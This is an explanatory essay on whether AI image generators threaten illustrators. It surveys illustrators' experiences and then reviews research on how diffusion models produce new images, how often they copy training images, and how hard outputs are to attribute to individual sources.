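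It would then protect whoever does the directing. An art director who hires an illustrator already sets the task, picks among sketches and asks for changes. An art director who can do all that with a model may not need the illustrator. Sometimes the commission still goes to an artist. In *Your article about AI doesn't need AI art*, Cath Virginia, an art director at The Verge, describes the AI artwork that the New Yorker hired David Szauder to make for a profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It shows a cluster of disembodied faces hovering around Altman's head. Virginia thought the magazine should not have used AI art.

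Crabapple, by contrast, holds that models are unoriginal and replace people anyway. The experience of Ain Moses, a 25-year-old in Malaysia, shows how that can happen. According to SmarterArticles, a publisher hired her as an illustrator and then had her type prompts and tidy up the results. She said she had become "a prompt editor". A person still operated the software, as the tool view predicts, but the drawing job had gone. She resigned, and her Instagram post about it reached around seven million views and brought her commissions to draw.

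In New York Cartoons' *Death of Illustration by a Thousand Prompts*, the cartoonist Jason Chatfield says he uses Adobe's image generator, Firefly, "all the time" and finds it useful. He also says AI is destroying commercial illustration, including the entry-level jobs that gave young artists a start.

Those entry-level jobs matter to the argument because many of them involved unoriginal work. Hohnstadt says low-budget work was where beginners learned to deal with clients and built a portfolio. D&AD (2026), a British organization that gives awards for design and advertising, titled part of its report on AI "The work was the training". If that is true of illustration, models that can only do routine work could still reduce the number of people who go on to do original work. The trade might therefore be shrinking in twenty years even if all three premises hold today.

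Illustrators also disagree about whether using AI is good for them. Oscar Senonez (2026), in *DISCONNECTION*, expects that AI "won't wipe out the craft, but it may well speed it up". He thinks publishers with thin margins will want books in weeks instead of months, and that illustrators who refuse to try AI won't keep up. A freelancer and former art director argues on the illustration blog Muddy Colors that using AI makes illustrators "less employable", because a distinct voice sustains a career. Both could be right about different clients. But if clients pay for distinctiveness and using AI erodes it, illustrators have less reason to be reassured by the conclusion that models will remain tools.

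### Would cheaper pictures mean more work?

A more optimistic argument is that cheap pictures will lead people to want many more pictures. One example of new demand is Untold, a voice-journaling app for which the branding studio The Working Assembly used AI illustrations. A reader asked why the studio hadn't commissioned an illustrator, and May (2026), in *I questioned TWA's use of AI illustration in a branding project*, put the question to its founder, Jolene Delisle. She said she didn't want a fixed library, and that the pictures are meant to respond to each user's emotions and experiences and to evolve as the person uses the app.

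No illustrator could paint a picture for every entry in every user's journal, so most of those pictures did not take work from anyone. But an illustrator could have painted a fixed library of pictures, and the studio might have ordered one if it could not have generated pictures for each entry.

Growth in pictures is also different from growth in work. Roughly:

illustrators' hours = pictures bought × share made by illustrators × hours per picture

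Take a publisher that buys 100 pictures a year, all from illustrators who spend ten hours on each. That is 1,000 hours. Suppose prices collapse and the publisher buys 1,000 pictures, of which illustrators make 5 percent by hand. Demand for pictures has grown tenfold, and illustrators have 500 hours of work. If illustrators instead made all 1,000 with a model, at an hour each, they would be back at 1,000 hours, though nothing guarantees the same pay per hour. (The numbers are invented, but the same sum applies to real ones.)

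Adobe, which sells image generators, makes a related claim in *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026). It reports "redistribution rather than replacement" and a rise in job postings for creative professionals. That category is much broader than illustration, and freelancers find much of their work without job postings. Work could move from illustrators to other creative professionals and still count as redistribution.

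### Paying for the human hand

Some clients may pay for illustrations because a person made them, regardless of novelty. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, Paul Ryding said that his 25th year as a freelance illustrator had been his best, and that he had responded to AI by selling his work as "handcrafted" and "human-made". He reminds clients that they "may not care where their illustrations come from, but audiences do". Another illustrator, Nikki Scioscia, went back to pencil and ink on paper for a client who wanted customers to be able to tell that a human hand had made the work.

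Ryding and Scioscia are selling a picture's origin. A model that could draw any new combination would not compete with that directly, just as a perfect print does not compete with an original drawing. So this market would survive even if the premise about models were completely wrong. It depends on how many buyers care about origin and whether they can trust the label. Scioscia's client wanted the artist's hand to be visible in the drawing itself, which helps only as long as models can't fake a convincing pencil line.

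## Why a model trained to reproduce its data makes new images

A diffusion model that learned the exact, or ideal, score of its training set could only copy its training images. Real models make new images, so they do not learn this score exactly. Researchers understand the reasons fairly well for small models, but much less well for the large ones that illustrators compete with.

### The ideal score can only copy

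Suppose the network receives a noisy picture x in which the original image survives with weight √ᾱ. The original was one of the training images, since the program had no others to spoil. A training image that needs only a little noise to become x is a likelier source than one that needs a lot. The noise follows a bell curve, so a candidate's likelihood falls off exponentially with its squared distance from x:

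weight of image i = exp(−(distance from x to √ᾱ × image i)² / (2 × (1 − ᾱ)))

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Because training penalizes squared error, the best guess is the average of the candidates, each counted according to its probability:

best estimate = p₁ × image 1 + p₂ × image 2 + p₃ × image 3 + …

ideal score = (√ᾱ × best estimate − x) / (1 − ᾱ)

The ideal score always pulls the picture toward a weighted average of training images. An average of many pictures is a blur, but Kamb and Ganguli describe a feedback between probability and pull that leads the sampler to a copy of one image. At high noise levels the training images are almost equally probable, with one slightly ahead by chance. This shifts the average slightly toward that image, so the sampler moves the picture a little closer to it. Moving closer raises the image's probability,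 which shifts the average further toward it. Meanwhile 1 − ᾱ is shrinking, so the same difference in distance has a growing effect on the probabilities. Soon one training image has practically all the probability, and the sampler finishes on it.

### Two training images on a number line

The process is easy to follow with a training set of two one-pixel images, a white one at +1 and a black one at −1. The weighted average then simplifies to

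best estimate = tanh(√ᾱ · x / (1 − ᾱ))

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0 in the middle. The table gives the best estimate at two noise levels.

| Noisy pixel x | Heavy noise (ᾱ = 0.1) | Light noise (ᾱ = 0.99) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.963 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 1.000 |

Under heavy noise the curve is almost a straight line, and the estimates are cautious grays. Under light noise it is almost a step: a pixel barely on the white side of zero gets the answer "white" with near certainty. (Negative values of x give the same numbers with a minus sign.)

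A few large DDIM steps from x = 0.5 at ᾱ = 0.1 show the feedback. The first estimate is 0.17. At ᾱ = 0.5 the pixel has moved to 0.45, and the estimate has risen to 0.57. At ᾱ = 0.9 the pixel is at 0.56 and the estimate is 1.00, so the sampler moves the pixel to white. Unless a pixel starts at exactly zero, it ends at +1 (white) or −1 (black).

The same thing happens with millions of images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, mention one exception, a training set whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but no real set comes near that size. Every new image a diffusion model makes is therefore the result of an error in its score. Most possible errors in a score would produce garbage, so we need to explain why these errors produce recognizable pictures, such as herons.

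### Smoothing fills in the gaps

Neural networks have trouble learning a function that jumps from black to white within a few hundredths of a unit, as in the light-noise column of the table, and they tend to learn a more gradual one. This may help explain why the model makes new images.

In *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, Chen (2025) trained small two-layer networks to match the ideal score for the same two training points at one low noise level, with a penalty on large weights. The networks matched the ideal score near +1 and −1. In between, they replaced the jump with a straight ramp, which was longer when the penalty was stronger.

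At low noise, nearly all the training examples lie close to +1 or −1, so a network can be quite wrong between them without raising its training error much. A steep jump would require large weights, so it makes sense that the network learns a ramp instead. Chen proved that the ramp is close to the smoothest function that stays within a given small error of the ideal score.

If δ is the distance from each training point to the start of the ramp, a noisy point within δ of a training point still collapses onto it. A point x on the ramp moves outward only to x / (1 − δ). When δ is 0.5, for example, a point at 0.3 ends at 0.6, where the ideal score would have sent it to 1. The outputs therefore cover the whole stretch between the two training points, with some landing exactly on the ends, so the same model copies from some starting noises and makes something new from others.

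Real images are not scattered evenly through the space of all possible pixel values. They are thought to lie near a much thinner surface within it, which researchers call the data manifold. Photographs of a heron turning its head, for instance, would trace out a curve. Chen placed training points along a line in a space with more dimensions and found that smoothing affects the directions differently. Along the line, the pull toward individual training points weakens, so the samples spread out between them. The pull toward the line itself stays as strong as before, so the samples still land on it. (Simply stopping the sampler early doesn't achieve this, because it leaves the training images with some noise on top.)

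Chen then put the training points on a circle and trained the networks without the penalty on large weights. The samples fell on nearly straight segments joining neighboring points, forming a polygon that was closer to the circle when there were more training points. By analogy, a model trained on many photographs of the turning heron could produce an angle that none of them shows. If it had only two photographs, from very different angles, the images on the segment between them would be something like double exposures.

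The smoothed networks in these experiments are tiny, and Chen calls the setup "vastly simplified". Chen also cites earlier experiments suggesting that image models do learn smoother scores than the ideal one. This smoothing seems to contribute both to their generalization and to their hallucinations, because the images it produces between training examples may not make sense.

### Copying comes later in training

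Even if jagged functions are hard to learn, a network might learn them given enough time. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this on 32-by-32-pixel grayscale photographs of celebrities' faces, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. They counted an output as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far from it as the second nearest.

A network with 4 million parameters reached its best picture quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Quality then stayed flat, and for a while no outputs were copies. Copying began after roughly 300 steps for each image in the training set. With 1,000 faces, that is about 300,000 steps, three times as many as the network needed to make good pictures. With 16,000 faces, it is nearly 5 million. At that rate, this network would probably start copying before it could make good pictures if it were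 trained on fewer than about 330 faces.

Small training sets lead to copying even when the network doesn't see each image more often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that after any given number of steps every network had seen every image equally often. Copying still began later with larger sets. They attribute this to two parts of the ideal score, a smooth part that hardly depends on the particular images and a jagged part that does. Networks learn smooth functions faster than jagged ones, and more training images make the jagged part slower to learn.

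Wider networks reached both stages sooner, in proportion to their width. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent the jagged part, so it never copies its training images, however long it trains.

These networks had between 1 million and 16 million parameters, and the researchers trained them on faces with a plainer optimization method than most developers use. With Adam, the more usual method, they saw the same two stages on artificial data after many fewer steps. The exact numbers won't carry over to a commercial model, but the results give developers reason to expect few copies from a large and varied training set, and to worry about pictures that appear in it many times. To find out how often a released model copies, researchers have to test that model.

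### Two networks that drew the same face

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues found stronger evidence that models learn more than their particular training images (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023). They split face photographs into two sets with no pictures in common, trained a separate network on each, and gave both networks the same starting noise.

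When each training set had 100 faces or fewer, each network reproduced faces from its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000 faces, the outputs resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks drew nearly the same face, and it didn't resemble the closest match in either training set. The researchers had removed duplicates beforehand. They got similar results with photographs of bedrooms.

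Copying does not easily explain this. The two training sets had no pictures in common, so networks that retrieved stored pictures would have had to retrieve different ones. The face must come from something the two sets share, such as how faces in these photographs tend to look, together with the tendencies of this kind of network.

Gifford and Dai removed one picture or one artist's pictures, whereas Kadkhodaie and colleagues in effect replaced the entire training set and still got almost the same output. But the replacement images came from the same collection of celebrity portraits. Two sets of 100,000 watercolors by different groups of painters might differ much more, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model would draw the same way without a particular school of illustrators.

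### Mixing patches

Smoothing explains how an output can lie between training images, but not how its pixels are arranged. For one kind of network, Kamb and Ganguli's theory explains the arrangement and can predict individual pictures.

The theory concerns convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image. Each output pixel therefore depends only on a window of nearby input pixels (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance). A network with these limits cannot compute the ideal score, because that requires comparing the whole noisy picture with whole training images. Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for the best possible score within these limits.

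The formula is the weighted average from before, except that each pixel gets its own set of weights. The pull on a pixel comes from averaging the central pixels of patches from the training images, each weighted by how well its patch matches the same-sized patch around that pixel. The feedback now operates separately in each neighborhood, so a patch near the top left may settle on a piece of one training image while a patch near the bottom right settles on a piece of another.

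With equivariance alone, the model could only produce training images shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, it could mix images, but a patch in the top left corner could only come from the top left corner of some training image. With both, it can put any training patch anywhere, producing a patch mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli proved that every pixel in a finished picture has exactly the color at the center of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings.

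Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3×3 pixels. The ideal score can produce only those two pictures, but the patch version can produce any picture in which each pixel is black or white and matches the majority color in the 3×3 block centered on it.

A single black pixel on white fails this rule, because its block has one black pixel and eight white ones. Black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide also fail, because each block has only three pixels of its center's color. Stripes two pixels wide pass, with six out of nine. (The edges wrap around, so the right side of the picture adjoins the left.) A solid 3×3 black square fails at its corners, where only four of the block's nine pixels are black, but a 4×4 square with its four corners removed passes everywhere.

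With two blank training pictures, the rule allows nearly 4.9 million different patterns of vertical stripes in a picture 32 pixels wide, as well as blobs and winding shapes.

None of these pictures is a copy, and some contain edges, which no training image has. Edges can appear because a patch only has to be closer to plain black than to plain white, or the reverse, without matching either exactly. Mixing patches can therefore produce a pattern that is missing from the training set, but only by accident, and nothing in the process favors a meaningful pattern over a meaningless one.

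### How well the patch theory predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the two resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They used small images of handwritten digits, clothing, celebrities' faces, and everyday objects and animals (the standard CIFAR-10 collection). They chose the theory's one adjustable setting, the size of the window at each noise level, to match the trained networks.

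For convolutional networks without attention, the median r² between the theory's predictions and the networks' images was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the images and the type of network. An r² of 1 means a perfect prediction. This is a demanding test because the theory had to predict particular new pictures, including the odd ones.

Faces were a partial exception. One of the two network types, the U-Net, drew better-organized faces than the theory predicted, and a version of the theory in which patches keep their original position predicted them better. The U-Net's window can cover the whole picture, so it can determine each pixel's position. This helps with portraits because the eyes are nearly always in the same place.

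Most larger image models also use self-attention, which breaks the theory's assumption of locality by letting each part of the picture draw on every other part. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from a network with self-attention, the unmodified patch theory reached a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal score. In many of these pictures, the network seemed to have cut a recognizable object out of the predicted mosaic and smoothed the background behind it. In others, it drew a coherent object that looked little like the prediction. Attention appears to contribute much of what makes the objects recognizable, and the theory doesn't describe how.

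### Why trousers come out with three legs

The theory also explains a well-known fault. The networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves, and shoes with two toes. The formula made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise.

A diffusion model can draw trousers with the wrong number of legs because the window, the area around each pixel that the network uses to compute it, shrinks during denoising. The window is large early on, when the broad layout forms, but late in denoising it is less than about 5 pixels across. By then, one side of the picture may be turning into a trouser leg while the network computes the other side without any information about it. Each leg looks right up close, but the calculation doesn't check how many there are.

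The same explanation probably accounts for some of the extra fingers that Molly Crabapple complained about in 2022, and Kamb and Ganguli do mention fingers. But Stable Diffusion uses attention, which can carry information from one finger to another, so the trouser result doesn't show how much of the problem has this cause. If the problem is mainly that distant parts of the image don't share information, better sharing should fix it, and illustrators would be unwise to count on bad hands as lasting protection.

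### Does locality come from the network or the pictures?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional design. If they are right, the theory might not apply to transformers such as PixArt-α, which have no built-in preference for nearby pixels.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the training images. In photographs, neighboring pixels tend to be similar and distant ones much less so, so nearby pixels are the most useful for removing noise from a given pixel. They showed that even the best linear denoiser, a plain weighted sum of pixels with no convolutional structure, relies mostly on nearby pixels. When they switched to specialized sets of images, the pattern of useful pixels changed drastically. They conclude that the network's main role is to pick up the locality already in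 the data.

This fits with an earlier comparison of several network designs. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the designs had the same local tendency.

But the network's design matters too. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained slightly different networks on the same 1,000 faces and gave them the same starting noise. The standard network made new and fairly realistic faces. A network with one more stage that shrinks the picture, which widens the window, mostly copied the training faces. Removing a stage gave badly distorted faces, and using fewer internal channels gave blurry ones. Because the networks had the same data, these differences suggest that locality doesn't come only from the data.

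Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found tendencies that come from the network itself. Their denoisers broke a picture into wave-like patterns that followed its contours, then shrank the patterns that were mostly noise. They did this even on artificial images for which it was not the best method. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks but reports that a transformer does not appear to have the same tendency.

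The data probably make local denoising a good strategy, and the network's design probably determines how closely the model follows that strategy and what it does when the strategy works poorly. A developer could therefore change how much a model copies and how strange its new images are by changing the design and using the same training set.

### How far this reaches large models

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) compared the competing formulas in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*. They generated 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a trained network, then tried to predict those pictures with each formula from the same starting noise.

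| Method of prediction | r² on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal score | −0.14 |
| Linear filter (uses only average colors and pixel correlations) | 0.72 |
| Patch theory of Kamb and Ganguli | 0.66 |
| Patches derived from pixel correlations, Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Best patch method of Niedoba and colleagues | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 |

The ideal score predicts the networks' images less accurately than a flat average does, which is strong evidence that these networks don't copy their training sets. In the last row, a network with a different design produced nearly the same images, which agrees with the experiment on the two sets of faces.

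The linear filter uses no patches, yet it has a higher r² than two of the three patch methods. Much of the agreement is probably in broad areas of light and color, which a blurry average can also get right. The pictures from the patch methods captured the overall structure, but had fine-grained flaws and didn't hold together as wholes. A high r² is therefore weaker support for the patch mechanism than it first seems. The formula also reproduces specific errors, like the third trouser leg, and this is stronger support.

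Niedoba and colleagues say a substantial gap remains between the formulas and real networks. Their images were at most 64 pixels on a side, and most had a single subject. A commissioned illustration usually has several subjects that must relate to one another, and may have hundreds of times as many pixels.

Other work from 2026 is on a similar scale. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the patch theory to models that build a picture from a fixed set of values instead of continuous ones. With eight possible values, the formula and the trained network picked the same top value for a pixel in CIFAR-10 images 92 percent of the time for 3×3 windows, but only 82 percent for 7×7 windows. The researchers name attention-based models as a next step. *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026)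 used handwritten digits and a grid of +1s and −1s.

Large text-to-image models differ from these in important ways. The formulas don't include a caption, which strongly affects what appears in the picture. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the image, so a patch there represents a larger and more abstract piece of the picture than a few pixels. The general parts of the explanation are the most likely to carry over, namely that the ideal score only reproduces training images and that networks learn a smoother function when they have plenty of data. Evidence that a network trained on tiny pictures of trousers builds its images as patch mosaics does not establish that Stable Diffusion does the same.

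### What the mechanism means for the competing views

The artists in the lawsuit based their argument on the goal of training, which is to reproduce the training data, but real models don't fully reach that goal. A model trained on enough varied data normally makes new images.

The artists' word "collage" fits the small convolutional networks fairly well, but the scale is different from that of drawings cut up with scissors. The networks use large pieces early, when noise hides everything but the broadest shapes. By the end, the pieces are only a few pixels wide, and a piece of gray feather or pale sky that small could have come from a great many photographs.

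Neither smoothing nor patch mixing steers a model toward a look that its training set lacks, so neither meets Elgammal's standard. The stripes that came from blank pictures show that mixing can produce something that wasn't in the training set, but producing them by accident doesn't amount to developing a style.

New combinations are harder to explain. Suppose a model has seen photographs of herons and woodcuts of ships. Averaging one of each, pixel by pixel, gives a ship with a faint bird over it, and no amount of smoothing between pixel values will produce a woodcut of a heron. Recombining patches doesn't obviously work either, because the carved lines would have to follow the shape of a wing that no woodcut in the training set contains. A model could still succeed if it had learned "heron" and "woodcut" as separate features and interpolated between those instead of between pixels. The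 theories here don't describe such features, so they leave the question open.

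## When outputs copy training images, and when they cannot be traced to any

Within months of Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, researchers began checking how often it copied its training images.

### The first searches for copies

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, counted an output as a copy if it contained an object or background that appeared identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as cropping or flipping. An output showing a new painting above a copied sofa would count. To find matches, they used programs that turn each picture into a list of numbers and compare the lists. They tried ten such programs on ten test collections and kept the best. They made some of the collections by pasting part of one photograph into another.

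In one study, researchers first trained small models on celebrities' faces. With 300 faces, most outputs were extremely close to a training picture. With 3,000, the models copied only occasionally. With about 30,000, the outputs were on average no closer to the training faces than those faces were to each other.

To test Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated a picture from each of 9,000 random captions in its training set. About 170 pictures, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 for similarity to some training image (1 means identical), and they saw a good deal of copying among these. No picture matched the image whose caption had prompted it. Instead, certain phrases seemed to trigger copying. When a prompt ended in "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the outputs contained one particular sofa. This is the evidence closest to the collage that the artists' complaint describes.

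The 1.88 percent copying rate for these captions is probably too low, because the researchers were able to search only 12 million of more than 2 billion training images. One output was a version of *The Scream*, which was in the training set but not in the part they searched. But captions from the training set may lead to more copying than the prompts people normally type.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) used a stricter definition in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counting an output as a copy only if the whole picture was nearly identical to a training image. To look for the worst case, they took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, 175 million in all. Each picture started from different noise, so ten or more near-identical pictures among the 500 suggested that the model had memorized an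 image.

They found 94 copies by measuring distances between pictures, and 109 when they also judged by eye. The 109 copies amount to about one for every 3,200 captions, and they had chosen those captions because copying was likely. Of the copied images, 58 percent were photographs of a recognizable person, 17 percent were products for sale, 14 percent were logos or posters, and about 10 percent were other art and graphics.

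The two studies' rates differ so much mainly because one study counts the sofa as a copy and the other doesn't. Neither rate measures how often copying happens when an illustrator's client types an ordinary prompt.

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a Google model that was larger than Stable Diffusion and trained for longer on fewer images. It copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. That rate isn't quite comparable to Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000, because the larger set included less duplicated images. In a cleaner test, the researchers picked images unlike anything else in the training set. Imagen copied 3 of 500, while Stable Diffusion copied none of 10,000. So the amount of copying depends a lot on how developers build and train the model.

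### Why repeated images come back

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in the training set, partly because they had searched among duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues chose captions at random and still found that the training images that outputs closely matched appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a typical image.

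In the formula for the ideal score, an image that appears 100 times in the training set counts as 100 identical candidates in the weighted average, so it has 100 times the probability of an equally distant image that appears once. This may explain why a network that has to smooth over most of its training images can still fit a repeated one closely.

*From Modes to Memories* (2026) tested the effect of repeating training images, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs. The researchers repeated 64 of the images between 2 and 800 times each. By their figures, the repeated images made up about a fifth of the enlarged training set. When they generated 50,000 pictures, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of a repeated image.

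Removing duplicate training images reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained their model. In about a million outputs, the model reproduced 986 training images, down from 1,280. They expected removing duplicates to help more with larger training sets, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and copying.

### Copying in newer models

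It is much harder to say how often current models copy. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that developers now remove duplicates and choose training images more carefully, which reduces copying. As a result, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the only model with a large public list of prompts known to produce memorized images, and researchers couldn't run comparable studies on others. Outsiders also can't search the training sets of closed products.

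The available evidence is patchy. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses a set of 10 images that Midjourney's version 6 appears to have memorized, and 74 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are examples that people happened to find, so they can't show how often models copy, but they suggest that copying didn't end with the first generation of models.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) audited about 2,500 outputs from each of two older models, Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion. It tested whether any output was closer to a human-made picture than human-made pictures in the same style usually are to each other. The threshold should have flagged about 1 percent of the outputs by chance, but it flagged none for Stable Diffusion and at most 7 (0.28 percent) for Latent Diffusion. This is evidence against systematic copying, but it can't rule out rare copies, and an audit of this kind misses a copy of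 any picture outside its comparison set.

A model can also contain memorized images that don't turn up in normal use. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a prompt, by repeatedly adding noise to a picture and removing it. Two of the images were living rooms, one with a yellow chair and one with a white couch. Online shops use these rooms as templates and paste different artworks onto the wall, which is probably why they appeared so often in the training data. Other researchers had already traced both rooms to duplicated training images.

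So exact copies are probably rarer in newer models, but the reason to think so is mostly that developers have cleaned their data.

### Recognizable without being a copy

A model can draw a new picture of Spider-Man that matches no training image. Under the definition that Nasr and colleagues used, this isn't memorization, but it may matter more to the character's owner than a copied training image would.

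*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4, with 1,809 prompts covering 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Most models produced a recognizable version of the subject for 30 to 45 percent of the prompts. When the prompt described the subject without naming it, the average was still 27 to 28 percent. The share of requests blocked ranged from about 1 percent for Stability AI's models to about half for one of Amazon's.

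The percentages are rough, because the program that judged the pictures was right only 67.7 percent of the time on a separate test and tended to flag protected characters and logos where there were none. The result also does not measure copying, since most of the prompts were meant to produce a particular character, face or logo.

Training a model only on openly licensed images doesn't stop it from drawing characters that other people own. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man as drawn by CommonCanvas, a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licenses, which let others reuse a picture. The paper also shows training images of some of these characters, presumably photographs of costumes, toys or displays. The photographers' licenses don't cover the rights to the characters.

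### Taking one source out of the training set

A generated picture may depend on a training image it doesn't resemble, and a search for look-alikes would miss this. The direct test is to remove that image, train the model again, generate from the same noise and see whether the picture changes. Testing every image this way would mean training thousands or millions of models.

Dai and Gifford (*Nature Communications*, August 2026) avoided the retraining with a method they described in an earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They train an ensemble of networks, each on a different part of the data, and average the networks' noise predictions at each denoising step. To remove a source, which may be an image, a person or an artist, they switch off every network trained on it and average the predictions of the rest.

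This works only if switching off the networks that saw one artist doesn't also switch off every network that saw another. Dai and Gifford ensure this by giving each source a different combination of networks, always the same number of them. With four networks, two per source, there is room for six artists:

| Artist | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
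| A | saw | saw | | |
| B | saw | | saw | |
| C | saw | | | saw |
| D | | saw | saw | |
| E | | saw | | saw |
| F | | | saw | saw |

Switching off networks 1 and 2 would show what the model would draw without artist A. Networks 3 and 4 were not trained on A's work, and their combined training data includes work by each of the other five artists. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the ensemble. Most of the real ensembles have 22 networks, which gives 705,432 ways to choose 11.

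They repeat this for every source, which gives one alternative version of the picture per source, and then measure

counterfactual radius = distance from the picture to the most different alternative

A radius of zero means the model would have drawn the same picture had any single source been left out. In the 2024 version, this happened for 14 of 3,731 handwritten digits, using an ensemble limited to pure black and pure white. With continuous colors, an exact zero is unlikely, so the practical question is whether anyone could see the difference.

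MIT reports that the researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images, and that the pictures were about as good as those of ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law:

radius ≈ c / Nᵏ

Here N is the number of training images, and c and k are positive constants fitted to the results. Every tenfold increase in the training set therefore divides the radius by the same factor. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford extended the fitted line to 100 million images and got a radius they judged imperceptible. They call the trend attribution decay.

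Removing everything by one artist also had less effect when the training set was larger. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary by the picture-licensing specialist Paul Melcher, describes two examples. With 1,336 artworks in the training set, one output most resembled a painting from the 1400s that scholars credit to either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's work, the output changed a great deal. With 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas Jones hardly changed the output they were testing.

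Switching off half the networks also discards part of what the model learned from everyone else, so a large change in the output could have little to do with the missing artist. A tiny change is stronger evidence that the output depended little on that artist. The networks' outputs probably become more similar as their training sets grow, much as Kadkhodaie and colleagues' two networks generated the same face after training on different photographs.

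To check whether the switching had caused the decay, the researchers also used the slower method of training 1,282 separate models, on small sets of handwritten digits. The decay still appeared, as it did when they removed a constant fraction of the data, when they used models that respond to text prompts, and under four measures of similarity.

### One file is not one work

The experiments remove one source at a time, so they can miss the influence of a picture that has near duplicates elsewhere in the training set. Dai and Gifford's 2024 version lists one-at-a-time removal as a limitation. This limitation matters a great deal for artists whose work others have copied, reposted or imitated.

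The one-file test also gives an odd result for memorized images. The living room with the yellow chair is as clear a copy as anyone has found. But if hundreds of shops posted that room, deleting one of the files would hardly change the output, so the copy would be unattributable under the test precisely because the image was repeated so often. The test would identify the source only if someone first grouped all the versions of the room together and treated them as one.

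Kaptur says that Dai and Gifford suspect redundancy explains the decay, and that they point out that removing duplicates, the usual remedy for copying, might make outputs easier to attribute.

Some press coverage left out the study's limits. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) said that someone could remove all of Picasso's work from the training data and the output might still resemble a Picasso. That could happen only if the model had learned the look from somewhere else, such as reproductions or imitators. Dai described a similar case to Yavuz (2026) in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, but he called it speculative, and it depended on traces of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* remaining in the data. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* went further and said in its headline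 that the study makes such proof impossible. But the study doesn't cover artists who find near copies of their own pictures.

Artists as a group are still indispensable. Dai told Yavuz that if you took out every artwork, "obviously the model wouldn't exist". He also noticed a perverse incentive if training on people's work counts as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

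The largest training set had 162,770 images, while commercial models learn from roughly a billion. If the power law continues to hold, a typical output of a commercial model depends even less on any one source. But commercial models are also trained on captions that often contain artists' names, and a prompt that names a living illustrator may draw mostly on the few hundred pictures captioned with that name. Somepalli and colleagues found that prompts naming a famous painting and its painter often reproduced the painting, with varying accuracy. Removing every version of the painting from the training set would probably change those outputs. The experiment can't test this on Stable Diffusion or Midjourney as they are, because it needs a model built from parts that someone can switch off.

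Dai and Gifford found that, at large scale, removing the training image an output most resembles rarely made much difference to the output. An illustrator who sees an output similar to their own drawing may be right that the model learned from them, but the similarity alone is poor evidence that this drawing caused that output. Similarity is stronger evidence when the output is a near copy, though Kaptur puts the rate of near copies in production models at only about one in a million.

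### Tracing a style or an object

An illustrator may care more about whose style a picture is in than about which training image it came from. Other researchers have built methods for identifying the style, and these give more definite answers, partly because the question is easier.

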